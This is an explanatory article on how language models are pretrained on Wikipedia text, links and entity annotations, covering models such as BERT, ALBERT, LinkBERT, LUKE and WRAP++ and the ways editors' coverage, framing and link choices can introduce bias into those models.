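# Wikipedia as training data for language models, and the biases it introduces

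## Why language models are trained on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia, launched in 2001, that volunteers write and edit. By late 2026 it had 348 active editions, each in one language and with its own editors, and more than 68 million articles in total. Developers have long used its text to train language models, which are computer programs that assign probabilities to words in context. Chatbots, translation systems and many search engines depend on these models. Wikipedia's volunteers decide which subjects deserve an article, what to say about them and which articles to link, and a model trained on their text may reflect those decisions as well as the facts. Researchers have tried to establish whether, how and how strongly these decisions affect models.

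### How a model learns from raw text

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model processes a large body of text before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Nobody labels this text by hand, because developers use a self-supervised objective, a training task whose right answers come from the text itself. In masked language modelling, the model fills in a hidden word, such as "daughter" in "Ada Lovelace was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron", using the words on both sides. In next-word prediction, the objective behind most of today's chatbots, the model gets only the words to the left, "Ada Lovelace was the", and has to predict what follows. This is harder in this example because "mathematician" and "first" would also fit, while few words besides "daughter" fit before "of the poet Lord Byron".

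The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where tokens are words or pieces of words. The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that appears in the text. For example, a p of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average penalty.

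A model reaches the lowest possible average loss when its probabilities match the proportions in its training text. If a certain run of words is followed by "daughter" 40% of the time and by "mathematician" 5% of the time in that text, the model does best by giving those two words probabilities of 40% and 5%, even if the proportions in the world are different. In practice most runs of words occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and it reproduces a smoothed version of the proportions in its text. The objective still rewards a model for picking up a lopsided habit of wording, because that habit is a regularity in the text.

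To make a prediction, the model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its representation. The list depends on the neighbouring words, so "Byron" gets different lists in a sentence about poetry and a sentence about Byron Bay in Australia. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. If the training text often puts women's names near words for family, the representations can reflect that association even in sentences the model has never processed.

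BERT, a Google model, is a historical example of a language model trained mostly on Wikipedia (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). It learned to predict missing words from the words on both sides. Its training corpus contained 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia, about three quarters of the total, and 800 million from BooksCorpus, a collection of some 7,000 self-published books. The team used only Wikipedia's running text and discarded lists, tables and headers.

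To use BERT, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues did this for eleven language tasks, each time starting from the same pretrained parameters, and reported that anyone could repeat any of the results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Pretraining became popular because fine-tuning needed so little computation. But reusing the pretrained parameters also means that every application built on the model starts with the effects of any flaw in the pretraining text.

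### What the encyclopedia offers a developer

Developers train on Wikipedia partly because its licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0, lets anyone copy, alter and republish the text, even for profit, if they credit it and release adaptations on the same terms. (People dispute whether a chatbot that draws on Wikipedia must give such credit in its answers.) Developers can also download a whole edition at once instead of crawling the site page by page. Wikimedia Enterprise, the data service of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, says a dated snapshot is usually good enough for pretraining and lets developers know exactly when the corpus ends. Dated snapshots also help researchers study bias, because outsiders can examine the same text that went into a model, which is seldom possible with a corpus scraped privately from the web.

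Wikipedia also provides long passages of continuous prose. Devlin and colleagues called it "critical" to work from whole documents because they needed such passages, and a well-known alternative corpus contained only shuffled sentences. A Wikipedia article stays on one subject, often for thousands of words, and its headings show which paragraphs belong together.

Another reason to train on Wikipedia is its links, which people add one at a time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WRAP++*, treat a link as a human judgment that one page matters to another, and they chose Wikipedia partly because it has so many links. They had one language model write questions that a reader could answer only by combining two articles, then used the questions and answers to train another, the openly published OLMo-3. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and counted a question as correctly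 answered if any of 128 attempts contained the right answer. The smaller version of the model correctly answered 45.1% of questions when the training articles were paired using links, compared with 43.5% when they were paired at random. The links therefore carried useful information, though the gain was modest.

Wikipedia articles also come with identifiers for the people, places, organisations, works and things they describe. Each article has a page number within its language edition and usually a code in Wikidata, a companion database. The Wikidata code is the same across languages, so the 10th Tank Corps of the Red Army is Q12061605 in both English and Russian. These codes let a program distinguish two people with the same name, and let a researcher compare the German and Japanese articles about one person.

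The amount of Wikipedia text available for training has grown since BERT. *FineWiki* (Penedo, 2025), released by the AI company Hugging Face, contains 61.6 million pages in 325 languages, taken from August 2025 snapshots. Zhou and colleagues put the English part, about 6.6 million pages, at roughly 8.4 billion tokens. A token is often shorter than a word, so this figure is not directly comparable with BERT's 2.5 billion words. The number of pages is a poor guide to the amount of text. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more than twice as many pages as the German one but takes up a third of the space.

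FineWiki keeps the headings, lists, tables and mathematics that earlier releases often lost. It leaves out reference lists, navigation boxes and categories, and stores the fact panels at the side of articles separately from the text. It also drops pages in non-English editions that are mostly in English, and very short pages without a fact panel. These are sensible ways to clean a corpus, but they also affect which subjects remain in it, and the person preparing the dataset chose them without taking part in the editors' debates. Models described as "trained on Wikipedia" can therefore have been trained on rather different texts.

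Further training on Wikipedia improves a model's recall of facts, at least by one measure. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller OLMo-3 model on about 8 billion more tokens of plain FineWiki text, its success rate on SimpleQA rose from 34.8% to 39.2%. They acknowledge that most SimpleQA questions have answers in Wikipedia. The test is therefore a fair measure of how well the model absorbed Wikipedia, but it reveals little about the model's knowledge of subjects Wikipedia neglects.

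### The rules that shape the text

Editors of the English Wikipedia follow a notability guideline when deciding which topics get their own article. A topic is presumed to merit one if it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". Passing mentions, press releases and autobiographies do not count. Reliable sources are those with editorial integrity, such as peer-reviewed journals, authoritative books and reputable news media. They may be in any language and need not be online, and editors generally expect more than one. The guideline describes Wikipedia as a "lagging indicator" because a subject must receive attention elsewhere before it gets an article.

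Even editors with no prejudice would therefore produce an uneven encyclopedia. If newspapers and publishers ignored a chemist in the 1950s, nobody can properly write an article about her until someone publishes an account of her work. Some of the skew in Wikipedia's choice of subjects is older than Wikipedia, so recruiting different editors would remove only part of that skew.

The notability rule determines only whether an article may exist. The central policy on its contents is the neutral point of view, which requires editors to present the significant published views on a subject fairly and in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The policy explicitly rules out weighting views by their popularity among editors or the public. It also applies to links, images and categories. An article can therefore comply fully and still reproduce any slant in the published sources.

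Editors normally link a subject only at its first mention in an article or major section, which keeps the page from filling with links. When these links are used as ready-made labels for training, they therefore capture the first, usually fullest, form of a name, but most later references, such as "she" or "the physicist", have no label. Other editions set their own rules.

### What counts as bias

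In *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015), Wagner, Garcia and colleagues noted that Wikipedia's editors are mostly white and male, and looked for several ways this might affect the articles. The biases that matter for language models include coverage bias and framing bias. Coverage bias is a skew in which subjects have articles and how long those articles are. Framing bias, which they call lexical bias, is a skew in what editors write about those subjects and the words they use. For example, a sentence introducing Ada Lovelace as Lord Byron's daughter is true and easy to source. But if editors introduced women through their fathers and husbands more often than they introduced men through their mothers and wives, the encyclopedia would have a framing bias even if every sentence were accurate.

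Link bias is a skew in which articles link to which others. Wagner and colleagues measure it among biographies with the quantity

L(g₁, g₂) = log [ P(to g₂ | from g₁) / P(to g₂) ]

where g₁ is the gender of the person whose article contains the link and g₂ that of the person it leads to. Suppose that 10% of all links between biographies lead to women, but only 5% of those that start from men's biographies do. Then L(men, women) is log 0.5, or about −0.69. A value of zero would mean that the starting article's gender made no difference. Subtracting L(men, women) from L(women, men) tells whether women's articles lean towards men's more than the reverse. Their measure for wording has the same form, with the frequency of a word in place of the destination of a link.

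The link measure uses the encyclopedia's own average as its baseline. Coverage has no built-in baseline, so a finding of coverage bias means little unless it comes with a statement of what the right coverage would have been. The baseline could be the world's population, which is about half female; the set of people listed in other reference works; or other text corpora, such as news or general web pages.

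Whether Wikipedia appears to cover women less than men can depend on which list of notable people it is compared with. For *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016), Wagner and colleagues wanted a complete, unbiased list that was independent of Wikipedia, but they concluded that nobody could obtain one and used three imperfect lists instead. Women made up about 12% of the people in the largest, from the database Freebase, and 2% of those in another, from a book on eminent figures in the arts and sciences before 1950. An encyclopedia that covered everyone in that book and nobody else would show no gender gap when compared with it, even though 98% of its biographies would be about men. The other two lists were not independent of Wikipedia, since Freebase took some of its data from it and Pantheon included only people with articles in more than 25 of its language editions. The paper found no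 significant difference in coverage between the sexes using the three lists, but notes that in an earlier comparison with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the articles missing from Wikipedia were disproportionately about women.

Wikipedia's bias can be measured against population figures, other reference works or other training corpora. Population figures show how closely the text reflects the people a model will serve, and other reference works help to separate bias that Wikipedia's editors add from bias already in the historical record. The comparison with other corpora is the useful one for a developer deciding what to train on, because Wikipedia could represent the population poorly and still be less skewed than the web pages that would replace it.

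### From an editor's choice to a model's use

To hold that Wikipedia's biases cause trouble in language models is to hold five things, each of which could be false while the ones before it are true:

1. Editors choose which subjects to cover, how to describe them and what to link.
2. Their choices leave the text skewed by a stated standard.
3. The training task samples the skewed part of the text. A skew confined to tables could not have reached BERT, and a model trained on running text alone gets the words of a link without its destination. The developer also sets the sampling weight, the share of training drawn from a source, which may exceed the source's share of the available text.
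4. The model learns the skew, so that its probabilities or representations differ from those it would have had without that text.
5. Some use of the model is affected: a search ranks people differently, say, or a program that sorts job applications makes more mistakes about one group.

An audit of Wikipedia articles can show only that the text is skewed. Testing a trained model can show that it learned a stereotype, but not that the stereotype came from Wikipedia, because novels and news reports contain the same ones.

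Bias can be measured in the pretrained model itself (upstream bias) or after further training for a particular use (downstream bias). In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured both in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. To measure upstream bias, they compared the probabilities the model gave to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", after correcting for how likely each pronoun was with the occupation hidden. To measure downstream bias, they fine-tuned the model to recognise occupations from online biographies and compared its success on biographies that used "she" with its success on those that used "he".

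In experiments by Steed and colleagues, bias in a fine-tuned model mostly did not come from the pretrained model. Many researchers had assumed that it did, a view Steed and colleagues call the bias transfer hypothesis. After they reduced the gender associations in the pretrained model, the fine-tuned version was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he". The make-up of the fine-tuning data, particularly the share of each occupation's biographies that used "she", accounted for nearly all of the bias in that task.

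## Learning from pairs of sentences and passages

While masked language modelling uses the words of an article as the correct answers, other self-supervised objectives use the way editors arrange Wikipedia, including which sentence follows which, which paragraphs share an article, and which articles link to each other. Most of these are sentence-pair tasks, in which the model judges how two passages are related. The developer writes a rule that draws pairs from the corpus, some with the relation in question (positive pairs) and some without it (negative pairs). The rule matters for bias because it determines how often each article appears in training and which of the editors' choices count as correct answers.

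### Next sentence prediction

BERT learned to predict hidden words and, at the same time, to tell whether one passage followed another. Devlin and colleagues built each training example from two passages. Half the time the second passage came directly after the first in the corpus, and half the time it was chosen at random. In their examples, a sentence about a man going to the store is followed by one about him buying a gallon of milk in the consecutive pair, and by one about penguins in the random pair. They called the passages "sentences", but most were much longer, and a pair could run to 512 tokens. Wikipedia's long continuous passages supply the consecutive pairs, and a random passage nearly always comes from an article on a different subject.

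For each pair, the model gives one probability to the label "next" and another to "random". The penalty has the same form as the one for a hidden word:

loss = −log p(r | A, B)

where A and B are the two passages and r is the correct label. A model that guesses pays 0.69, and one that gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 pays 0.02. Devlin and colleagues added this penalty to the one for hidden words and trained the model to reduce the sum. The finished model labelled 97% to 98% of pairs correctly.

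To test whether the task was useful, they trained another model without it, an experiment called an ablation. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Scores fell by about half a point on two other tests, one of logical relations between sentences and one of reading comprehension.

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite conclusion. They retrained BERT on Wikipedia and books with several input formats. With paired passages and next sentence prediction, the model scored 78.7 on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and 64.2 on RACE, a set of English reading exams from China. With continuous text from one document at a time and no next sentence prediction, it scored 79.7 and 65.6. They suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have stopped training the model on next sentence prediction but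 kept the paired inputs. Half the inputs would then still have joined two unrelated passages, leaving the model less continuous text to learn from. The final RoBERTa model was trained without next sentence prediction.

Their experiment also showed a small benefit from Wikipedia's division into articles. Text that stopped at the end of a document gave slightly better results than text that ran on into the next one. Liu and colleagues still let text run on in their later experiments, because inputs of uneven length were awkward to process.

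### Sentence order prediction

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued in *ALBERT* that next sentence prediction was too easy. The passages in a negative pair come from different documents, so besides not being consecutive, they usually differ in topic. A model can reject a passage about penguins after one about shopping because the topics differ, without learning how one sentence leads to the next. Predicting hidden words already teaches a model a good deal about topics, so the extra task adds little.

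Lan and colleagues replaced next sentence prediction with sentence order prediction. A positive pair is again two consecutive passages from one document, but a negative pair is the same two passages in reverse order. Both versions have the same subject and words, and the model has to work out which passage should come first. Lan and colleagues trained three otherwise similar models on Wikipedia and books, and tested each on both pair tasks and five language benchmarks.

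| Pair task used in training | Accuracy at next sentence prediction | Accuracy at sentence order | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| Next sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
| Sentence order prediction | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

The model trained on next sentence prediction did no better than chance at putting passages in order, which supports the argument that it had learned to spot changes of topic. The model trained on sentence order did fairly well at next sentence prediction, and scored about one point higher on the benchmarks.

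A model could also learn framing bias differently from the two tasks. Suppose that Wikipedia's biographies of women turned from career to family more often than its biographies of men. In next sentence prediction, a model could lower its loss by rating a passage about children as more likely to follow a passage about a female chemist's career than one about a male chemist's. In sentence order prediction, the original and swapped versions both contain the passage about children, so knowing that it tends to accompany women doesn't help. The model could gain only by learning a usual order, such as family before career. This is an inference from how the tasks work, and neither Devlin and colleagues nor Lan and colleagues tested it. Both models also learned to predict hidden words, and could have learned the same association that way.

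Tests on Wikipedia text can make such models look better than they are. *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (2021) points out that BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and the similar model XLNet all trained on long stretches of Wikipedia, and may have memorised which sentences go together. All four were much worse at judging whether a document was coherent when it came from a different kind of source than their fine-tuning examples. The paper concludes that they had a limited grasp of coherence in general, though differences in style between the sources also played a part.

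When Lan and colleagues added a large amount of other text to ALBERT's training data, its average score rose from 80.1 to 80.8, but its scores on both versions of SQuAD fell. They attributed the drop to SQuAD's passages coming from Wikipedia. SQuAD scores therefore partly measure how closely the training text resembles Wikipedia. Most of the tasks described below have been shown to work on SQuAD or on other questions with answers in Wikipedia.

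### Matching a query to a passage

A search engine or question-answering system has to find a few useful passages among millions. BERT can rate a passage's relevance to a question well if it processes the two together, but it would have to repeat the work for every passage in the collection. A faster method turns the question and each passage into separate lists of numbers, then scores a pair by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The system can prepare the passages' lists in advance. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Tasks for Embedding-based Large-scale Retrieval*, estimate that comparing 1,000 questions with a million passages this way takes a fraction of a second on ordinary processors, while the BERT method takes hours on much faster hardware.

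Training has to give a query and its proper passage a higher score than the query and any other passage. If f(q, d) is the score of query q and passage d, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp f(q, d) / Σ exp f(q, d′) ]

where the sum runs over the proper passage d and all its competitors. Suppose the proper passage scores 3 and three competitors score 1, 0 and 0. The fraction is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1 + 1), or 0.81, and the loss is 0.21. Summing over every passage in Wikipedia would take too long, so developers process thousands of pairs together in a batch and let the other passages in the batch serve as competitors. Nobody has to pick the negative pairs.

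Few developers have millions of real questions with known answers to use as positive pairs. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made substitutes from Wikipedia with the inverse cloze task. In a cloze exercise, a reader uses the surrounding text to fill a gap. In the inverse task, the model gets the missing sentence and has to find the surrounding text. One of their example sentences describes animals that are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators. It calls them only "they", so the model has to match the sentence to a passage about zebras without being given the name.

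Lee and colleagues took the sentence out of its passage in 90% of examples and left it in for the rest. When they always took it out, the system's score on questions people had typed into Google fell by almost 10 points, because the model never learned that shared words are a useful clue. The score fell by 6 points when they always left it in, because the model could look for the identical sentence.

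They then had the system answer questions using the 13 million passages that made up the English Wikipedia of December 2018. They compared it with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. On three sets of questions from people who did not know the answers, the new system gave the exact answer 7 to 19 percentage points more often than BM25. On SQuAD, it gave the exact answer only 20.2% of the time, against 33.2% for BM25. The people who wrote SQuAD's questions were looking at the paragraph with the answer, so the questions repeat many of its words, which favours BM25.

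The inverse cloze task needs only paragraphs, so it would work on almost any well-written text. Chang and colleagues added two tasks that depend on the way Wikipedia's editors organise articles:

- In body first selection, the query is a random sentence from an article's opening section and the passage comes from the same article. The task relies on the convention that the opening section summarises the rest.
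- In wiki link prediction, the query is a random sentence from an article's opening section, and the passage comes from a different article that links to it. The task relies on editors' judgment that the two subjects are related.

"Pre-training Tasks for Embedding-based Large-scale Retrieval" describes a model pre-trained on Wikipedia, using 50.2 million pairs for the inverse cloze task, 17.5 million for body first selection and 24.9 million for wiki link prediction. After fine-tuning on 1% of the questions in Google's Natural Questions dataset, the model ranked the right passage in its top 100 for 82.8% of the remaining questions, compared with 28.0% for BM25 and 3.0% for a model pre-trained only with masked language modelling. On SQuAD, also after fine-tuning on 1% of the questions, the model ranked the right passage first less often than BM25 did.

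Most of this improvement came without the links. On the Google questions, small models trained on a single task scored 77.1% with the inverse cloze task, 73.0% with body first selection and 56.9% with wiki link prediction. In a larger model, adding the other two tasks to the inverse cloze task raised the score from 79.8% to 81.3%, but the gain shrank to half a point with plenty of fine-tuning data. Chang and colleagues did not report a model that combined the inverse cloze task with only link prediction, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from the links.

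Later work drew on more of an article's structure. *Wikiformer* (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2023) built queries by joining an article's title to the headings that lead down to a particular section, then trained a model to prefer that section to its neighbours under the same heading. Because the negative passages come from the same article, the model cannot rely on a change of topic, which was the weakness Lan and colleagues had found in next sentence prediction. Another task matches whole articles using the "See also" lists that editors add by hand. Editors' wording also enters the training data directly, since a section heading such as "Marriage" or "Career" becomes part of a query.

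### Putting linked articles side by side

Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang (2022), in *LinkBERT*, used links to train a general language model. They returned to BERT's paired inputs and added a third kind of pair. They followed each Wikipedia passage with the next passage from the same article, a passage from a random article, or a passage from an article linked from the first passage, each a third of the time. The model was trained to predict which of the three kinds of pair it was given, a task called document relation prediction. The loss is the same as for next sentence prediction but with three labels, so assigning them equal probability gives a loss of 1.10.

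The model also had to predict hidden words in both passages, and the links could help with that. For example, the article on the Tidal Basin in Washington links to the one on the National Cherry Blossom Festival, which explains that the cherry trees were a gift from Tokyo. A model that processes the two articles together can connect the Tidal Basin with Japanese cherry trees, though neither article makes the connection alone.

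Yasunaga and colleagues compared LinkBERT with versions of BERT that had the same amount of training on the same text. On six sets of questions that require finding the answer in a supplied passage, the middle-sized LinkBERT averaged 77.8 and the matching BERT 75.2. The difference was smaller on a general set of language tests, where LinkBERT scored 79.6 and BERT 79.2. The gains were larger where the model had to combine several documents. When the researchers added irrelevant documents to SQuAD's passages, BERT's score fell by 2.8 points and LinkBERT's by 0.5.

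They then tested what the links contributed, using a very small version of the model. When they replaced the real links with random ones, the advantage over BERT disappeared. When they instead connected articles that used similar words, the model kept more than half of the advantage. Editors' links therefore carried some information that comparing vocabulary missed.

### Turning links into questions

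Next-word prediction has no separate task for pairs of texts, but developers can still use Wikipedia's links to choose which texts to combine. For WRAP++, released in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues trained OLMo-3 on questions that another language model had written from pairs of articles. They looked for pairs joined by a dual link, where articles A and B link to each other, or by a co-mention, where A links to B and both link to a third article. The model writing the questions received the full text of A and B but not of the third article. When the researchers tried including that text, the results got slightly worse.

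For example, one question is based on the articles about the composer Ludwig Göransson and the film *Oppenheimer*. It describes a composer who turned down the film *Tenet* and the composer who took the job instead, and the task is to name the films that won them their second Oscars. The answer must give the facts in order before reaching a conclusion, and it may not refer to the articles, because the model being trained will not have them.

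English Wikipedia contains about 9.6 million dual-link pairs and 232 million co-mention pairs. Zhou and colleagues generated roughly one question for each pair, turning 8.4 billion tokens of articles into about 80 billion tokens of questions and answers. Training on these raised the smaller OLMo-3 model's score on SimpleQA from 34.76% to 49.13%, again with 128 attempts at each question. The larger model's score rose from 42.35% to 53.97%. Rewriting articles one at a time gave the smaller model 43.69% at best, and the material ran out after about 17 billion tokens.

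Links explain only a small part of the improvement. In the comparison of linked and random pairs, which used only about 8 billion tokens of questions, linked pairs led to a score of 45.11% and random pairs to 43.46%. Random pairing thus achieved 84% of the gain that linked pairs gave over the original model, even though it led the question writer to invent connections between unrelated subjects. Links may matter more for the quantity of useful text than for the value of each question, since they identify hundreds of millions of related pairs.

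Placing linked articles one after the other, without questions, raised the score only to 35.43%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the LinkBERT results, because the two studies tested different abilities. LinkBERT was given the relevant passage and had to find the answer in it, while SimpleQA requires a model to recall a fact from training.

The effect was also smaller in a more realistic setting. When Zhou and colleagues mixed 6 billion tokens of their questions into a 100-billion-token stage of OLMo-3's training, the model scored 37.58% on SimpleQA, compared with 34.74% for the usual mixture. The average over twelve other benchmarks hardly changed.

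### How the sampling of links can pass on bias

In wiki link prediction, each link can produce a positive pair whose query comes from the linked-to article. If a developer samples uniformly from all the links in Wikipedia, an article with 1,000 inbound links will supply queries for 100 times as many positive pairs as an article with 10, regardless of their quality. This is an inference from the method, not a measured result, and Chang and colleagues do not say how they sampled the links.

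Such a difference becomes a bias between groups if one group receives fewer links. Suppose that 20% of biographies are about women, but only 10% of the links to biographies lead to them. If links are sampled uniformly, women's biographies will supply the query in 10% of the pairs. The average woman's biography will then appear less than half as often as the average man's (0.5 times its proportional share, compared with 1.125 times for the man's). These figures are hypothetical, but researchers have measured gender differences in Wikipedia's links.

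Yasunaga and colleagues worried that popular pages such as "United States" would turn up too often, so they made the chance of picking a linked article inversely proportional to its number of inbound links. Their aim was variety rather than fairness. If a passage links to one article with 1,000 inbound links and another with 10, the method picks the less popular one 99% of the time. If the passage links only to the popular article, the method still picks it, so the correction makes the frequencies more equal but not the same. Leaving out the correction lowered the small model's question-answering scores by about one point, so developers may be able to reduce this kind of link bias without losing accuracy.

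In the invented example, the correction could at most raise women's share of the pairs to about 20%, their share of biographies, and it can't help people who have no article. It also doesn't change what each biography is paired with. If editors mostly linked to a woman's biography from the articles about her relatives, a model would still learn about her mostly from pairs with those articles.

Zhou and colleagues describe no such correction in WRAP++. Co-mentions produced 96% of their questions, and every co-mention requires article A to link directly to article B. An article with 1,000 inbound links can therefore be article B in up to 1,000 questions, and an article with 10 in at most 10. Their figures show a tilt towards prominent subjects. The typical second article in a pair was about 9,600 characters long, roughly twice the length of the first, which they attribute to the linked-to article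 tending to be the more prominent one.

Having more pairs about some people than others does not by itself prove that a model is biased. The model might learn enough about an obscure chemist from ten examples, and a thousand might add little to what it knows about a famous one. If the difference does matter, the model will most likely find or recall facts about well-linked people more reliably, which is a different fault from stereotyping the others.

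None of the three papers that built training pairs from links in these ways measured the effect on bias. Yasunaga and colleagues warn that LinkBERT could reproduce the biases of other language models, including those about race and gender, but report no test of this. In an ablation, they trained one small model with the correction for popular articles and one without it, but compared only how well the two answered questions. Testing the same two models on questions about well-linked and poorly linked people would show whether the correction makes a difference.

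## Learning about people, places and things

A Wikipedia link connects a few words in a sentence to a particular entity, such as a person, place or thing. Developers have used these links as the correct answers in entity tasks, which train a model to predict, recognise or check which entity a piece of text refers to. The best-known designs date from 2019 and 2020, and few developers still use them in their original form. However, they make it easy to see how an editor's decision to write an article or add a link affects training.

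### How a link becomes a label

Suppose an article contains the sentence "Lovelace published her notes in 1843", and an editor has linked "Lovelace" to the article on Ada Lovelace. The linked word is the mention, and the target article is its label. A program can use the link to identify this Lovelace as the mathematician and not, say, the poet Richard Lovelace. The editor added the link to help readers, but it also means the developer doesn't have to label the mention. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) extracted 115 million mentions labelled in this way from the English Wikipedia.

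### Hiding whole names

BERT hides individual tokens, so it often leaves part of a name visible. *LUKE* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "The Lord of the Rings" with only the last word hidden. A model can fill that gap from the rest of the title and learn nothing from the surrounding sentence. If the whole title is hidden, the model has to use the rest of the sentence to predict it.

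ERNIE, which the Chinese company Baidu introduced in 2019, learned by filling in whole names and phrases. (An unrelated model from the same year, also called ERNIE, takes a list of the entities in a sentence as an extra input.) Google's REALM, from 2020, used a version of this method called salient span masking, which hides names and dates. In "Ada Lovelace was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron", it might hide "Lord Byron", and the model would have to predict her father's name. REALM could also search Wikipedia for a passage that helped.

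Neither method needs links, because a program that recognises names can select the words to hide. The correct answer is the hidden words themselves, so it is the same for two people who share a name, and nothing in the task indicates that they are different people.

Salient span masking was very effective for quiz questions. *Entities as Experts* (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020) lists results for T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on the quiz collection TriviaQA. T5 had to answer without searching any text. It got 42.3% of the questions right after ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, and 53.3% when its developers added a stage of salient span masking between the two.

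Training a model to fill in hidden names also has a drawback. Févry and colleagues trained a model of BERT's design on Wikipedia with whole names hidden, and compared it with the original BERT on fill-in-the-blank questions. It scored slightly higher on questions adapted from SQuAD (16.0% against 14.1%) but clearly lower on questions about everyday concepts, with answers such as "fly" or "happy" (10.4% against 15.6%). BERT was also trained on books, so the training text differed, but Févry and colleagues attribute the lower score to the masking. Training on names leaves less training on everything else, and those names are the ones Wikipedia's editors had reason to mention.

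### Spotting swapped names

In *Pretrained Encyclopedia*, Xiong, Du and colleagues (2019) trained a model called WKLM to detect swapped names in Wikipedia articles. Their program replaced some of the entities in an article with others of the same type, and the model had to classify each name as original or replaced. If "Lord Byron" becomes "John Keats" in the sentence about Ada Lovelace, the grammar is still correct and the father is still a poet, so detecting the swap requires some knowledge of Lovelace. Many swaps were probably easier to detect, because the program took its types from Wikidata, which classes every person as a human, so it could just as well have replaced Byron with a footballer.

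Xiong and colleagues found the names by starting from the links in each article, then searching the rest of the article for other names that Wikidata lists for the same entities. They made ten copies of each passage with different replacements, and never replaced two names in a row, because a sentence with every name changed could be true by accident.

For an entity e in a context C, the model gives a probability P(e | C) that the name belongs there. The loss is

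−log P(e | C) if the name is the original, and
−log [1 − P(e | C)] if it is a replacement.

A model that is 90% sure a name is original has a loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if the name is a replacement. Xiong and colleagues kept masked language modelling as a second task, but hid only 5% of tokens, compared with 15% for BERT, and never hid any part of an entity's name.

Xiong and colleagues tested WKLM on unfinished statements such as "the capital of France is", with 1,000 examples for each of ten kinds of fact. The model ranked several hundred possible answers, and an example counted as a success if a correct answer came in the top ten. WKLM succeeded 28.9% of the time on average, compared with 16.1% for the large version of BERT and 16.3% for GPT-2, an early next-word model from OpenAI. Results varied widely by kind of fact. On people's children, WKLM scored 63.5% and the large BERT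 6.0%, but on places of birth BERT did better, with 30.9% to WKLM's 23.2%. Xiong and colleagues suspect that BERT benefited because Wikipedia sentences tend to end with a place, as the test statements did.

The test uses facts about the most common entities, so its results are good evidence that the training helped with well-known subjects, but they don't show whether it helped with obscure ones.

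### Predicting entities from a fixed list

LUKE treats an entity as a kind of extra word. For the sentence "Beyoncé lives in Los Angeles", the model receives the five words and two more tokens, one for the singer and one for the city. Yamada and colleagues took the entity tokens from Wikipedia's links. They hid a random 15% of the words and 15% of the entities, and trained the model to recover both. Because they chose the words and entities separately, the name "Los Angeles" would usually still be visible when its entity token was hidden, so much of the task is working out which entity a visible name refers to.

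The model predicts the hidden entity with the formula

ŷ = softmax(BTm + b)

Here m is a list of 1,024 numbers that the model computes from the context. The matrix T shortens it to 256 numbers. B is a table with one row of 256 numbers for each entity, and multiplying a row by the shortened list gives that entity's score. The last term, b, adds one fixed number per entity, whatever the context. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If s is the score from the context, the probability of entity e is

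P(e | context) = exp(s_e + b_e) / Σ exp(s_k + b_k)

where the sum runs over every entity k in the table.

A table of this kind needs many parameters. Yamada and colleagues limited theirs to the 500,000 entities with the most links, and it still took up 128 million of the model's 483 million parameters. They labeled every other entity "unknown".

LUKE was the best published model on five tests when it came out. On one, where the model labels a phrase as referring to a person, a place, an event or one of six other general types, it scored 78.2, compared with 76.2 for RoBERTa, the model it was built from. The score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. Yamada and colleagues had also changed how the model relates words to entities, so predicting hidden entities may not account for all of the two-point gain.

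LUKE can still handle people outside the 500,000 limit. A developer can put a hidden-entity token over any name, and the model will compute a representation for it from the sentence. But LUKE was not trained to tell those people apart.

### Looking entities up in a memory

An ordinary model has to build its representation of Charles Darwin from the words "Charles" and "Darwin", which also occur in the names of the Charles River and an Australian city. Févry and colleagues gave their model, Entities as Experts, a separate memory with an entry for each of a million entities. Each entry is a list of 256 numbers, which the model learns from the text along with its other parameters.

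The model first processes a passage through four layers, as BERT would, and marks where each mention begins and ends. It combines the representations of the mention's first and last tokens into a query, h, and gives each memory entry v a score, v · h, by the same arithmetic that matches questions to passages in a search system. Each entry gets a weight

α_j = exp(v_j · h) / Σ exp(v_k · h)

and the model adds the weighted average of the entries to its representation of the mention. Eight more layers then process the passage with this information in place. During training the model compares each mention with all million entries. Afterwards it uses only the best 100, with almost no loss of accuracy.

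Févry and colleagues trained the model on three tasks at once: finding mentions, choosing the right entry for each linked mention, and filling in hidden words. They hid 20% of the mentions completely.

On TriviaQA the model answered 43.2% of questions correctly, slightly more than the ordinary T5 (42.3%), which has 30 times as many parameters. A version without the memory layer got 37.7%. T5 with salient span masking scored well above all three, at 53.3%.

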